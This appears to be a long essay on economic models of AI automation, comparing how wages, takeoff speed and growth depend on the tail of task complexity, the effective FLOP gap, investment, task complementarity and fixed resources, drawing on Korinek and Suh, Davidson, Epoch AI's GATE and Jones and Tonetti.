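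In the last scenario, a burst of automation, machines quickly take over a large part of human work but leave an endless tail of more complex tasks that only people can do. The wage still collapses much as it does in the aggressive scenario. Machines then take over the remaining tasks slowly while capital grows fast. Around year 9 there are enough machines to make labour scarce again, and the wage rises above the return on capital and keeps growing.

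This scenario is a good reason not to treat a wage collapse as proof that human work has run out. The same fall could precede a recovery or permanent irrelevance, and nobody could tell which from the wage alone. The recovery also takes years, a long time for someone who lives on wages. The household in the model owns all the machines and so shares in the growth, but a worker with no savings would have only the 0.50 wage.

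### When the new machines are computers

The results so far assume that firms can move capital freely between tasks. Korinek and Suh drop that assumption in an extension where capital is task-specific. Their main example is compute, and they suggest that this restriction may matter for the rapid rise of language models. If automation is slow and steady, the restriction makes no difference, because investors can build the small amount of new equipment in time.

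It makes a large difference after a sudden breakthrough. The table applies the extension to their calibration for a case where the automated share jumps from 60.8 to 70.8 percent and the economy has no computers yet for the newly automated tasks. Other capital is held at 4.6 units and labour at one unit.

| Stage | Units of compute | Wage | Return on compute | Return on other capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
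| Just after the breakthrough | 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.16 |
| People stop doing the new tasks | 0.34 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.23 |
| Compute earns no more than other capital | 0.76 | 1.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

At first, a unit of compute does the work of one person and earns the same wage, almost nine times the return on other capital. All new investment therefore goes into computers, which compete with workers and lower the wage by a fifth. Once people no longer do the newly automated tasks, more computers only raise the value of the remaining work, so the wage starts to rise while the return on compute falls sharply. After the last stage, investors put money into all kinds of capital again, and the wage regains its old level when the total capital stock is about a fifth larger than at the start.

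If capital could move freely, the wage would have dropped to 1.13 on the day of the breakthrough. With specific capital, it falls more slowly but by about the same amount. Very high profits on AI chips are then a poor guide to how workers will eventually fare, because in this model they come from a temporary shortage that investment removes. The wage is lowest just before those profits plunge.

The 0.76 units of compute cost about 30 percent of a year's output, which an economy could invest within a few years. But the example includes only one breakthrough. If machines mastered another batch of tasks before the wage recovered, the next decline would start from a lower wage.

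### How fast capital can really grow

The thresholds depend on G being 18 percent, and there is little evidence for that number. Korinek and Suh describe their A of 0.5 as standard in the literature, but in many growth models the level of A hardly matters, since changing it amounts to changing the units of output. In their model, it sets how fast a fully automated economy can expand.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) interprets A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, in an economy where machines can replace workers completely. At A = 0.5, a machine produces half its own value each year. If the economy reinvested everything, the stock of machines would grow by 40 percent a year after wear and tear and double in under two years. In the lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek recommends testing growth forecasts in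 a similar way, by asking how long robots and server farms would take to double themselves. He says he has no idea whether 20 or 50 percent a year is the better guess.

We can't settle the question by looking at today's economy either. An economy with an A of 0.3 and 47 percent of tasks automated has the same labour share, return on capital and capital per unit of output as one with an A of 0.5 and 61 percent automated, but G is 8 percent in the first and 18 percent in the second.

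Saving matters at least as much. The household saves roughly a quarter of output at the start of the simulations, and G assumes that it will eventually save 56 percent. If it kept saving 25 percent, capital in a nearly fully automated economy would grow by only 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.10, or 2.5 percent a year.

The next table shows how wages change under these assumptions when people lose 7 or 11 percent of their remaining tasks a year. These rates follow from a λ of 0.029 and the lower and central estimates of growth in effective compute.

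| Assumption | G | Long-run wage growth at λg = 7% | Long-run wage growth at λg = 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh's calibration | 18% | 14% | 14% |
| Less productive machines (A = 0.3) | 8% | 2% | collapse |
| Household less willing to shift consumption (η = 4) | 9% | 4% | collapse |
| Saving stays at 25% of output | 2.5% | collapse | collapse |

The same tail of task complexity and the same automation frontier can lead to either very fast wage growth or a collapse in wages, depending on how quickly people build machines. The thickness of the tail alone therefore doesn't determine whether wages rise.

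It's hard to say whether saving would rise or fall, because a higher return can do either, as Trammell and Korinek point out. People who live mainly on capital income now save more than people who live on wages, so saving could rise as income shifts towards capital. But some of the models they review assume that most capital is held by retirees, who have less reason to delay spending. The household in Korinek and Suh's model is unusually well placed to invest, because it receives all the gains from automation and knows what is coming. A fixed supply of land or minerals would slow capital growth further, while automated research could speed everything up.

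### When investment itself automates work

In Korinek and Suh's model, building more machines never moves a task from people to machines. That happens only when the automation frontier advances, at a speed the modellers choose. Investment therefore always helps workers in the model, but the assumption that it cannot speed up automation may be the weakest premise in the race between the two.

Trammell and Korinek describe a model where firms can use capital either as equipment for workers or as robots that replace them. Robots are possible from the start but too expensive. As equipment accumulates, wages rise until replacing workers becomes profitable, so automation starts without a technological breakthrough. If equipment's weight in production is one third and a robot that matches one worker costs 20 units of output, firms start building robots once each worker has 10 units of equipment.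 From then on, further saving no longer raises wages.

Better robots can draw equipment away from workers. In another of their examples, some production uses only robots and the rest uses people with equipment. If robots become twice as productive, owners shift capital towards them until both uses earn the same return. With the same weight of one third on capital, the wage falls by 29 percent unless workers also become more productive.

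In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) let the economy determine how fast the frontier moves. Doing a task produces data, such as recordings of a surgeon at work, which make machines better at that task, with diminishing returns. In their numerical illustration, doubling the data on a task makes machines about 15 percent more productive at it. Firms use machines wherever they are cheaper than people, so the frontier lies at the task where the two cost the same.

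If tasks are complements, machines in this model eventually take over almost all of them, but automation slows down by itself. With a fixed amount of capital and the 15 percent figure, the share of tasks people still do eventually falls in proportion to the inverse fourth root of time. If people still did 5 percent of tasks after ten years on that path, they would do 2.5 percent after 160. Under a Pareto tail with λg at 1 percent, the same halving would take 69 years.

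By Korinek and Suh's reasoning, such a slowdown should be good for workers. But Farboodi and colleagues find that wages rise at first and then stagnate, even when capital can grow and output explodes. They prove the slowdown only for fixed capital, since adding machines makes each one cheaper to use, which pushes them into more tasks. The wage results differ because the models have different tails. Korinek and Suh's remaining tasks are ones that machines can't do at any price, so nothing caps the wage. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, people keep a task only because a machine would cost more, so a worker can never earn more than it would cost to have a machine do the next task. Restrepo's model, which also lets computation do all valuable work, likewise ends with stagnant wages.

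Complementarity between tasks also has opposite effects in the two models. In Korinek and Suh's model, a lower σ raises the 9 percent threshold towards 18, so labour keeps a positive share of income under faster automation. In Farboodi and colleagues' data model, complementarity shifts production towards the tasks machines are worst at. People do more of those tasks and machines learn from the resulting data, so labour "trains its own replacement". Wages grow without limit only if tasks are very close substitutes (σ above 5 in their illustration), machines learn some tasks much more easily than others, and data from one task are useless for learning another. If data spill over, directly or through a chain of related tasks, machines take over nearly everything at any σ.

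The data model also makes the strong assumption that every task produces usable data and that machines improve without limit as the data accumulate. Farboodi and colleagues think this already describes self-driving cars. For much other work, AI companies have to hire lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce training data separately, a need that Farboodi and colleagues treat as temporary. If some work never produces usable data, people would keep tasks that machines can't do at any price, and wages could continue to rise.

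For all other tasks, a machine's cost matters more than whether it can do the task. If a machine can do a task but costs a hundred times a worker's wage, people will keep doing it until wages rise a hundredfold or computation becomes a hundred times cheaper. If the price of computation fell five- to tenfold a year, as *The Price of Progress* found for the price of reaching a fixed score on AI tests, the hundredfold drop would take two to three years.

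## The width of the distribution and the speed of takeoff

Wages hold up best when automation leaves investors time to build machines, and how much time they have depends on how widely the remaining tasks vary in complexity. If the automation frontier moves at a steady pace, takeoff time is the width of the distribution divided by the frontier's speed. Davidson based a 2023 model of takeoff on this calculation.

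### The effective FLOP gap

Davidson measures the width of the distribution by the effective FLOP gap, which is the effective compute needed to train AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks, divided by the amount needed for AI that can readily perform 20 percent of them. Cognitive tasks include the mental part of any job, such as a plumber's choice of how to fix a leak. His best guess for the gap is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, and he finds anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. He estimates that training AI capable of full automation would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, so 20 percent would take 10^32.

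Nobody can measure the gap directly, so Davidson estimated it from indirect evidence, some of it about GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models from OpenAI.

| Evidence | Reasoning | Gap, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Progress between models | GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and two more improvements of that size might cross the gap | about 5 |
| Differences between tests | On extrapolated trends, language models master some tests with 10,000 times less compute than others, and jobs vary more than tests | about 5 |
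| Brain size | People with 10 percent bigger brains score about 5 IQ points higher, so a tenfold bigger brain might add 120 points | about 2 |
| Length of tasks | Learning tasks that take a month may cost far more compute than learning tasks that take seconds | over 5 |
| Awkwardness of partial automation | AI that can slot into a fifth of existing work may be nearly good enough to do all of it | smaller |

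The companion post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* explains why the estimates differ so much. Machines may be much better suited to some tasks than to others, which would widen the gap. The post suggests that simple methods may have automated more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most worked on farms, without bringing machines close to doing the rest. The brain-size comparison ignores this because it treats intelligence as a single scale.

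The way existing jobs are organised, however, can make the distribution narrower in practice. Firms have arranged jobs around one person who knows the whole context, and rearranging them typically takes decades. If firms have only a year to adjust, AI may need to be almost as capable to take a fifth of the work as to take all of it. This extends the labour economists' idea of a strong bundle to the whole economy.

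### From two points to a curve

The gap fixes only two points on the distribution. His full *Takeoff speeds report* fills in the rest with a rule that each further order of magnitude unlocks more tasks than the last, and that the distance from about 1 to 20 percent is half the distance from 20 to 100. If the gap from 20 to 100 percent is four orders, the lower stretch is two orders wide. Korinek and Suh's bounded formula comes close to this curve if the simplest task takes 10^30 FLOP, the hardest takes 10^36 and β is 0.5, which gives 18 percent at 10^32. A β below 1 means that tasks bunch near the hard end, so automation speeds up as it approaches the limit.

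Davidson doubts his own rule, because he thinks the lower stretch is probably at least as wide as the upper one. But assuming that width would have clashed with the evidence in some scenarios. For example, if full automation took only 10^30 FLOP, automating 1 percent of tasks would have taken about 10^22, far less than the 3 × 10^24 that developers had already used on a single training run. AI should then have been able to add far more than $500 billion a year to world output, but its revenues were between $10 billion and $100 billion.

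The rule also has the odd effect of lowering the compute estimate for easy tasks when new evidence raises the estimate for hard ones, even though that evidence gives no reason to think easy tasks are easier. Suppose the hardest tasks turn out to need a thousand times more compute than he thought, while the requirement for 20 percent of tasks stays the same. The gap grows from four orders of magnitude to seven, so the lower stretch grows from 2 to 3.5, and the compute needed for 1 percent of tasks falls about thirtyfold.

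*GATE* uses a straight line instead. Its automation function is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C/C₀) / log(T/C₀),

where f is the automated share, f₀ is the share that AI already does, C is effective compute, C₀ is the level at which further automation starts and T is the level at which AI can do everything. Below C₀ the share stays at f₀, and above T it is 1. The ratio T/C₀ is the FLOP gap. If complexity is measured relative to C₀, the last fraction becomes log i / log Imax, which is Korinek and Suh's bounded distribution with β at 1, applied to the tasks that AI can't yet do. With f₀ at 20 percent and a gap of four orders, each tenfold rise in effective compute automates another 20 percent of all tasks.

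In this formula, *GATE* counts both the compute of the largest training run and the gain from letting a trained system use more computation on each task, up to a limit. Developers can therefore reach a harder task either by training longer or by using more computation each time the system does it.

### Crossing the gap at a steady pace

The table divides the width of the gap by three growth rates of effective compute. The slowest, about 2.5-fold a year, is the growth Davidson expected from human investment once developers could no longer devote a rising share of the world's chips to their largest training run. The other two are the lower and central estimates from Epoch AI's later data.

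| Effective FLOP gap | 2.5-fold a year | 12-fold a year | 50-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | 2.5 years | 11 months | 7 months |
| 2 orders | 5 years | 1.9 years | 1.2 years |
| 4 orders | 10 years | 3.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 8 orders | 20 years | 7.4 years | 4.7 years |

Takeoff takes twice as long if the gap is twice as wide or if developers gain half as many orders of magnitude each year. Davidson roughly estimates eight years for a gap of four orders of magnitude, assuming that developers cover one of the four quickly by using more of the world's chips.

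### Rising investment and help from AI

Effective compute in the largest training run is unlikely to grow at a constant rate during takeoff. It is the product of software quality, the FLOP that a dollar buys and the dollars spent. In the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson's simulation of takeoff, investors recognize the value of AI when it can readily do about 6 percent of cognitive tasks. The share of the world's chips used for the largest run then triples each year until it reaches a cap, and spending on hardware and software research also grows faster.

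AI also takes over part of the research. If it does half the tasks in AI research, people can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of each, so research output at least doubles. Running huge numbers of AI systems raises output further, but the half that people still do limits the gain. With Davidson's guess of about 0.67 for the elasticity of substitution, output can rise at most eightfold. With 20 percent of tasks automated, the gain is between 1.25-fold and twofold, and with 75 percent, between 4-fold and 64-fold.

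With *GATE*'s straight line, a gap of four orders of magnitude and growth of 2.5-fold a year, takeoff lasts ten years. If AI's help multiplies the yearly gain in orders of magnitude by 1/(1 − Φ), the lower figure for research output, takeoff lasts four years. Going from 20 to 60 percent takes three years, and going from 60 to 100 percent takes one. This simple calculation ignores that research gets harder as it advances, which the full model includes.

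In the full model, human investment alone takes about 12 years to cross the gap, and AI's help cuts this to about 5. In the five scenarios of the *Takeoff speeds report*, help from AI shortened takeoff by a factor of 1.7 to 4.5.

Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges he found plausible. The median takeoff lasted about three years. A tenth of the simulations gave takeoffs shorter than 0.8 years, and another tenth gave takeoffs longer than 12.5 years. The median is below five years partly because a low requirement for full automation leaves room for only a narrow gap above AI's current level. Draws with low requirements pulled the median gap down to 3.3 orders of magnitude. AI research may also be easier to automate than other work, which speeds up early progress. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which accompanies the interactive version,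 gives a median of 3.6 years.

If the requirement for full automation stays the same, a wider gap lengthens takeoff but makes full automation arrive sooner, because weaker systems become useful earlier and start speeding up research.

All these figures describe what AI could do. In his companion post, Davidson guesses that firms would take about ten years to go from using AI for 20 percent of tasks to using it for more than 95 percent, even if its abilities grew that much in three. Workers and organizations would resist being replaced, and people would be slow to hand over decisions.

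### Whether the gap is too narrow

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's draft argues that the range of human skill within one field, which the draft uses as part of its evidence for the gap, is weak evidence about it. The gap depends on how much harder the hardest economically useful task is for AI than the easiest one. AI passed the best human players of the board game Go while it was still unable to do most jobs, and only the very best Go players earn a living from the game.

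The reviewer also objects to how Davidson combined the evidence. The comparisons with brains leave out AI's uneven strengths, so they give only lower bounds on the gap. Averaging lower bounds makes no sense, because the gap must be at least as large as the largest one. Differences between kinds of task may also add to differences within each kind. AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, took about four orders of magnitude more compute to train than a language model of similar size. If the tasks within each kind also span four orders of magnitude, the easiest language task and the hardest task of AlphaStar's kind could be eight orders of magnitude apart.

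The objection to averaging is logically right, and Davidson accepts much of the reasoning behind it. His full report says that the brain comparisons underestimate the gap, but it keeps four orders of magnitude as the best guess, and the main reason it gives for going lower is that partial automation is awkward. The dispute matters less at today's speeds than it did in 2023. At 2.5-fold growth a year, eight orders take ten years longer than four, but at twelvefold growth they take less than four years longer.

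The reviewer expects a wider gap but still thinks takeoff could well be faster than the model predicts, because a new training or prompting trick might suddenly make AI much more capable. Davidson puts the chance of such a large jump at about 6 percent. A related objection is that better algorithms may do more than multiply compute by a fixed factor, since the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run. The reviewer calculates that if this pattern held from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP, a model that treats the advantage as a fixed multiple would underestimate it about 150-fold.

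GATE includes the option of using more computation per task in place of training, which the reviewer had also criticized the draft model for leaving out. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who commented on the paper, says GATE also better models how income from automation pays for new chip factories. Even so, Epoch AI describes GATE's outputs as conditional on the model's assumptions and does not present them as its own forecasts.

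### The 2025 update

The reviewer wanted someone to test the model against events. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecasting project's account of its own model, reports that compute and algorithms have since both improved faster than Davidson expected. With his chosen settings, the Full Takeoff Model originally predicted full automation of cognitive tasks in 2040. With newer data, its median falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034.

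A 2025 update raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to twelvefold a year, which moved full automation from 2040 to 2034. It also assumed that the best systems of late 2024, at about 10^27 effective FLOP, could already do 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research. Because the update kept Davidson's estimate that going from 1 to 100 percent of tasks takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute, this assumption lowered the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP. With both changes, full automation arrives in late 2028 in the central case, 2026 in an aggressive one and 2035 in a conservative one.

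Going from 10^27 to 2 × 10^32, or 5.3 orders of magnitude, takes just under five years at twelvefold annual growth, so full automation would come in late 2029 even without help from AI. The 2.5 percent is a judgement based on little data, but it hardly affects the date. If the true figure were 1 percent, the requirement would rise to 10^33, which would add about eight months. The width matters more, since two extra orders of magnitude would add almost two years.

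At the end of 2026, the aggressive case has failed, because people still do most of the world's work. The central case forecast that AI would be able to do at least 20 percent of AI research tasks by now and half by the end of 2027. This looks reasonable, although nobody has measured the share. The central case was too cautious about mathematics. It expected AI to write strong first drafts of academic papers by the end of 2026, but in November Levent Alpöge used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which several proof-checking programs confirmed.

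The evidence for the wider economy is weaker. Davidson estimates that AI able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year, and AI able to do 1 percent about $500 billion. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put the yearly revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion in December 2025, growing about fourfold a year. After another year at that pace, it would be about $80 billion. Revenue this low can't yet confirm that AI could do a fifth of cognitive work, but it doesn't rule it out either, because customers pay less than the work is worth to them and firms adopt AI slowly.

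The project also stopped using the brain to estimate how much compute full automation takes. Its model extrapolated the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete and forecast the full automation of coding in 2032.

### Takeoff when the tail never ends

Davidson's measure ends at 100 percent, so it works only if human work has a hardest task. On a Pareto tail, which has no hardest task, the time between two levels of automation is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the remaining shares. Going from 20 to 80 percent automated cuts the remaining share from 80 to 20 percent, a factor of 4. Going from 80 to 99 percent cuts it by a factor of 20, so it takes ln 20 / ln 4, or about 2.2, times as long.

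The next table compares such a tail with GATE's straight line and a gap of four orders of magnitude. The tail parameter λ is set at 0.2 so that the tail and the straight line both need three orders of magnitude to go from 20 to 80 percent. The times assume twelvefold growth a year.

| Step in the automated share | Bounded: orders of magnitude | Bounded: time | Pareto: orders of magnitude | Pareto: time |
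|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 80% | 3 | 2.8 years | 3 | 2.8 years |
| 80% to 99% | 0.95 | 11 months | 6.5 | 6 years |
| 99% to 99.9% | 0.045 | 2 weeks | 5 | 4.6 years |
| 99.9% to 100% | 0.005 | 2 days | no limit | never |

For the first three years, an observer could not use these milestones to tell the two economies apart. After that, one finishes within a year, while the other still has 1 percent of its tasks left six years later.

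The tail in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario is much thicker than Davidson's evidence suggests. With λ at 0.029, going from 20 to 80 percent of tasks automated takes about 21 orders of magnitude more compute, while Davidson thought eight was about the most for his whole gap, from 20 to 100 percent. If his evidence is even roughly right, λ is closer to 0.2 than to 0.03 over most of today's cognitive work. The rate of automation would then be about 7 percent a year under Moore's law and about 50 percent if compute grew twelvefold a year. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, wages collapse at any rate above 18 percent. But Davidson's evidence gives little information about the last few percent of tasks, which could still form a much thicker tail.

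A takeoff measure that covers endless tails needs another end point. One option is a fixed share such as 80 or 99 percent, but the table shows that the result depends heavily on the share chosen. Korinek and Suh's model suggests a less arbitrary end point, the date when labour stops being scarce and the wage falls to the return on capital. With a fixed stock of capital, that happens when machines can do 82 percent of all tasks, including those they took over long ago, but with fast enough investment and a thick enough tail it never happens.

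Takeoff speed can also be measured by output. The *Takeoff speeds report* cites a definition by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This definition works for any tail. But output also depends on how quickly people build machines, so the same distribution of tasks could produce a slow takeoff in one economy and a fast one in another.

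## Growth explosions: unautomated tasks, scarce resources and automated research

How fast output can double depends on how quickly people build machines and on which tasks machines can't do yet. In Korinek and Suh's model, unlimited machines for every automated task would raise output to (1−Φ)^(1/(σ−1)) times its level without automation. Output can't pass this limit until more tasks are automated.

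At σ = 0.5, halving the share of tasks left to workers quadruples the ceiling on output, because workers do twice as much of each remaining task and half as many tasks limit output. A lower σ weakens the second effect. The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of output without automation.

| Automated share | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.7 | 4 | 5.8 |
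| 90% | 18 | 27 | 100 | 345 |
| 99% | 316 | 720 | 10,000 | 119,000 |

Unlimited machines would raise output by less than these multiples in an economy that already has many machines. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, with σ at 0.5 and 60.8 percent of tasks automated, output starts at 2.14 and the ceiling is 3.25, so unlimited machines would add only 52 percent. Reaching the larger multiples requires the automation frontier to keep advancing and enough investment to keep up with it. At 99 percent automation, the economy would need almost 10,000 units of capital per worker to get halfway to its ceiling, and it starts with 4.6.

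The ceiling grows at the rate of automation divided by 1 − σ. For it to rise 30 percent a year, the usual threshold for a growth explosion, the unautomated share has to shrink by about 13 percent a year at σ = 0.5 and 18 percent at σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti estimated that this share has shrunk by 1.7 percent a year in American business since 1950.

### Why weak links slow growth

Jones and other economists who expect AI to change growth slowly usually argue from this ceiling. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes an example from Jones: the computer on an office desk is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the American economy kept growing at about 2 percent a year. The post connects this to the "O-ring theory" of economic development, named after the seal whose failure was enough to destroy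 the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, however good the other parts were.

Jones and Tonetti find the same pattern in what firms pay for computers. In American private business, the share of income going to computers rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. If tasks were easy to substitute for one another, that share would have grown as computers rapidly got cheaper. Its fall suggests σ is below 1.

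It is harder to say how far σ is below 1. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, the average estimate of the elasticity between capital and labour in one survey of the literature. One recent study estimates that elasticity at 0.5 to 0.7, and another at 0.4 to 0.5. Jones and Tonetti treat all of these as upper bounds on σ, because firms can also respond to cheap machines by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are. The reasoning is sound, but the data come from economies where people still did much of the work, so they are weak evidence of how tasks would combine if machines did 99 percent of them.

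A low σ limits how much output can grow when AI automates only some tasks. If AI became infinitely good at tasks that now account for a share s of national income, and nothing else changed, output would be (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)) times as large. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American income, so infinitely productive software would raise output by 2 percent at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1 percent at σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work at a third of income. Automating it with infinite productivity would raise output by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3.

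The small figure assumes that nothing else changes, which means that the people who used to do cognitive work stop contributing. If they make up half the workforce and all move into the remaining human tasks, output rises by 48 percent. If the economy also builds unlimited machines for the tasks it had already automated, output is 3.2 times as high, which over a decade would be growth of about 12 percent a year. Most of the effect therefore comes from workers and investors adjusting to AI.

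Jones and Tonetti's historical accounting also supports the weak-links view that better machines on a fixed list of tasks soon stop helping. If American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while their existing machines kept improving at the actual rate, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened.

### A slow explosion

The same paper then simulates the future. Part of output pays for research, which makes machines more productive. Better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, so automation accelerates. Jones and Tonetti use two rates of machine improvement relative to people. The first is 3.6 percentage points a year, the past rate across private business. The second is 9.5 points a year, which assumes that all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

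At the slower speed, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. At the faster speed, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. A newer version is a little faster. Its fastest scenario has growth of 13 percent by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

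Whether growth eventually explodes in this model depends on a feedback number, F. F is the percentage by which a 1 percent rise in output eventually raises output per person, through the research it funds. If F is above 1, each round of growth causes a larger one. Jones and Tonetti calculate an F of 0.95 for the slower speed and 2.06 for the faster one.

The 0.95 is too close to 1 to support a firm conclusion. It assumes that capital's share of income settles at about 36 percent. At 42 percent, the paper's own figure for 2023, F would be 1.16 and growth would explode. A rough formula puts the explosion 1/((F − 1)g₀) years from now, where g₀ is today's growth rate. With F at 1.16 and growth at 2 percent, that is about 300 years. For the faster speed, where growth starts at 4.2 percent, the formula gives 23 years, but the full simulation takes about 40 because weak links delay the explosion.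 An F above 1 therefore doesn't by itself imply an explosion this century.

Jones points out that production that depends on every task is also easy to disrupt. An AI system that is superb only at software could therefore do great harm to the financial system long before AI as a whole made the economy much richer.

### The case that bottlenecks are overrated

Epoch AI's *GATE* also treats tasks as complements but gives very different results. During the period of automation, growth is 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3 percent a year, or roughly 6 to 60 percent. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the default simulation can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

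This is consistent with the ceiling. *GATE*'s default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.61. With 30 percent of tasks automated, unlimited AI could raise the economy's total labour input about 2.5-fold, which is as much as five years of growth at 20 percent a year. The economy can therefore grow very fast for a few years while people still do most tasks. Sustaining that growth requires more automation, which in *GATE* arrives in time.

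Potlogea and Ho call the model's default prediction of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. To see whether they could lower it, they added three frictions: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt how far automation can go, and workers whose tasks disappear never move to other tasks. With all three, when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, growth was still 12 percent, about the peak rate of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century. It became explosive around full automation. They conclude that confident scepticism about explosive growth is hard to defend, and so is confidence that it will happen.

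*GATE* does badly on the one prediction that can be checked immediately. It implies that the world should have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, around a quarter of world output, when the largest announced project was $500 billion. Even with frictions on developers and investors, the model's first-year investment is about 15 percent of output. Potlogea and Ho see this partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI, though they accept that investors may know about obstacles that the model leaves out. Such obstacles seem more likely to explain most of the fiftyfold gap. Since investment also moves the frontier in *GATE*, the growth rates it predicts probably come too early, even if the mechanism is right.

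Ryan Greenblatt and the economist Ben Golub reviewed *GATE* at length for Epoch AI, and Jones and Korinek also gave feedback. Sceptics object that it ignores how slowly firms adopt technology and how much market power AI companies might have. Some AI researchers think it is too cautious, because it does not allow for a burst of software self-improvement without more chips or a bigger economy. *GATE* also leaves out all technical progress outside AI, which would add to growth.

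### What separates the forecasts

The rate of automation matters more than σ, although the two models differ in σ and the disagreement is often described as being about it. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement to the economists' belief in weak links. The table shows how fast the output ceiling rises for different values of σ and the rate of automation.

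| Remaining tasks automated each year | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (American business since 1950) | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| 7% (thick tail, effective compute growing twelvefold a year) | 10% | 14% | 18% |
| 20% | 29% | 40% | 51% |

Replacing Jones and Tonetti's σ with *GATE*'s less than doubles the growth of the ceiling, while raising the rate of automation from its historical level to 20 percent a year multiplies that growth by twelve. An economist who accepts a σ of 0.3 could therefore still expect explosive growth, provided the frontier moves fast enough and investment keeps up.

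Bayesian Investor makes roughly this complaint about Jones and Tonetti, predicting growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario assumes the pace of automation in the computer industry before 2018, when machines took over about 4 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Nobody has yet measured whether AI is automating tasks faster than that. Until someone does, people will probably keep arguing about σ when they disagree about the speed of automation.

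The models also differ in investment. Jones and Tonetti's economy always invests 20 percent of its output in machines. In *GATE*, investment maximizes the value of consumption over time, and about another 20 percent goes into AI immediately. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, capital can't grow faster than 18 percent a year in the long run, so a ceiling that rose by 29 or 51 percent would soon be out of reach.

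### Intelligence against physical production

*GATE* assumes that AI can replace people in every task without extra equipment such as robots, which Epoch AI lists among the model's unrealistic features. Kording and Marinescu instead assume that AI never takes over the physical sector of their two-sector economy, and that the two sectors are complements. More intelligence then adds less and less to output, which they call intelligence saturation.

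In the two-task economy with σ at 0.5, scarce physical production limits how much output can grow. If the two sectors start out equal, a hundredfold increase in intelligence raises output to 1.98 times its starting level, just short of the limit of 2. If displaced office workers doubled physical production, the limit would rise to 4.

Such an economy could invent cures and designs very quickly and still wait years for people to build the hospitals. But saturation is permanent only if machines never become able to do physical work. In Korinek and Suh's terms, robots are capital like any other, so once they can do physical tasks, people can build more of them and the limit rises. Kording and Marinescu's model seems a better guide than *GATE* to the next several years, when AI will probably be much better at thinking than at handling objects. It is less useful for an economy where robots can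 do most physical work.

### Resources that nobody can make more of

Robots and data centres need land, energy and minerals. Korinek and Suh extend their model to include a resource M in fixed supply. Output becomes

Y = A × X^α × M^(1−α),

where X is the combined output of all the tasks. Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas, and it means that the owners of the resource always receive the same share of income, 1 − α. Chips and chip factories don't count as fixed, even if they are scarce for a while, because people can build more of them. The rare minerals inside them might.

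With a fixed resource, each added machine leaves less land and fewer minerals for every machine to work with, so the return on capital falls even when machines can do everything. Once the return reaches 0.14, the household stops adding machines. The frontier keeps advancing, and eventually there are too few machines relative to people to keep labour scarce, so the wage drops to the return on capital. This happens in finite time however thick the tail is, as long as it thins towards zero.

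The final wage is also lower, at 0.14 instead of 0.50, because people compete with an enormous number of machines for the same minerals. Output in the automated economy eventually stops growing.

How soon this matters depends on the resource's share of income. Korinek and Suh chart an example with a share of 10 percent and a constant fraction of tasks automated each year. Wages peak after about 10 years and lose their premium over capital after 25. That timing doesn't follow from the values they use elsewhere. With A at 0.5, M set to 1 and 1 percent of the remaining tasks automated a year, the household would keep accumulating capital until it had about 118,000 units per worker, and labour would stay scarce for centuries. The chart probably uses faster automation or a much scarcer resource.

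A larger share makes the date much earlier. At 20 percent, the household stops at about 190 units per worker, and labour loses its premium once machines can do about 99.5 percent of tasks. That takes at most about 430 years at a 1 percent rate of automation and 60 years at 7 percent. The result holds for any tail, but on the timescale of a forecast, what happens still depends mostly on the tail and the frontier's speed.

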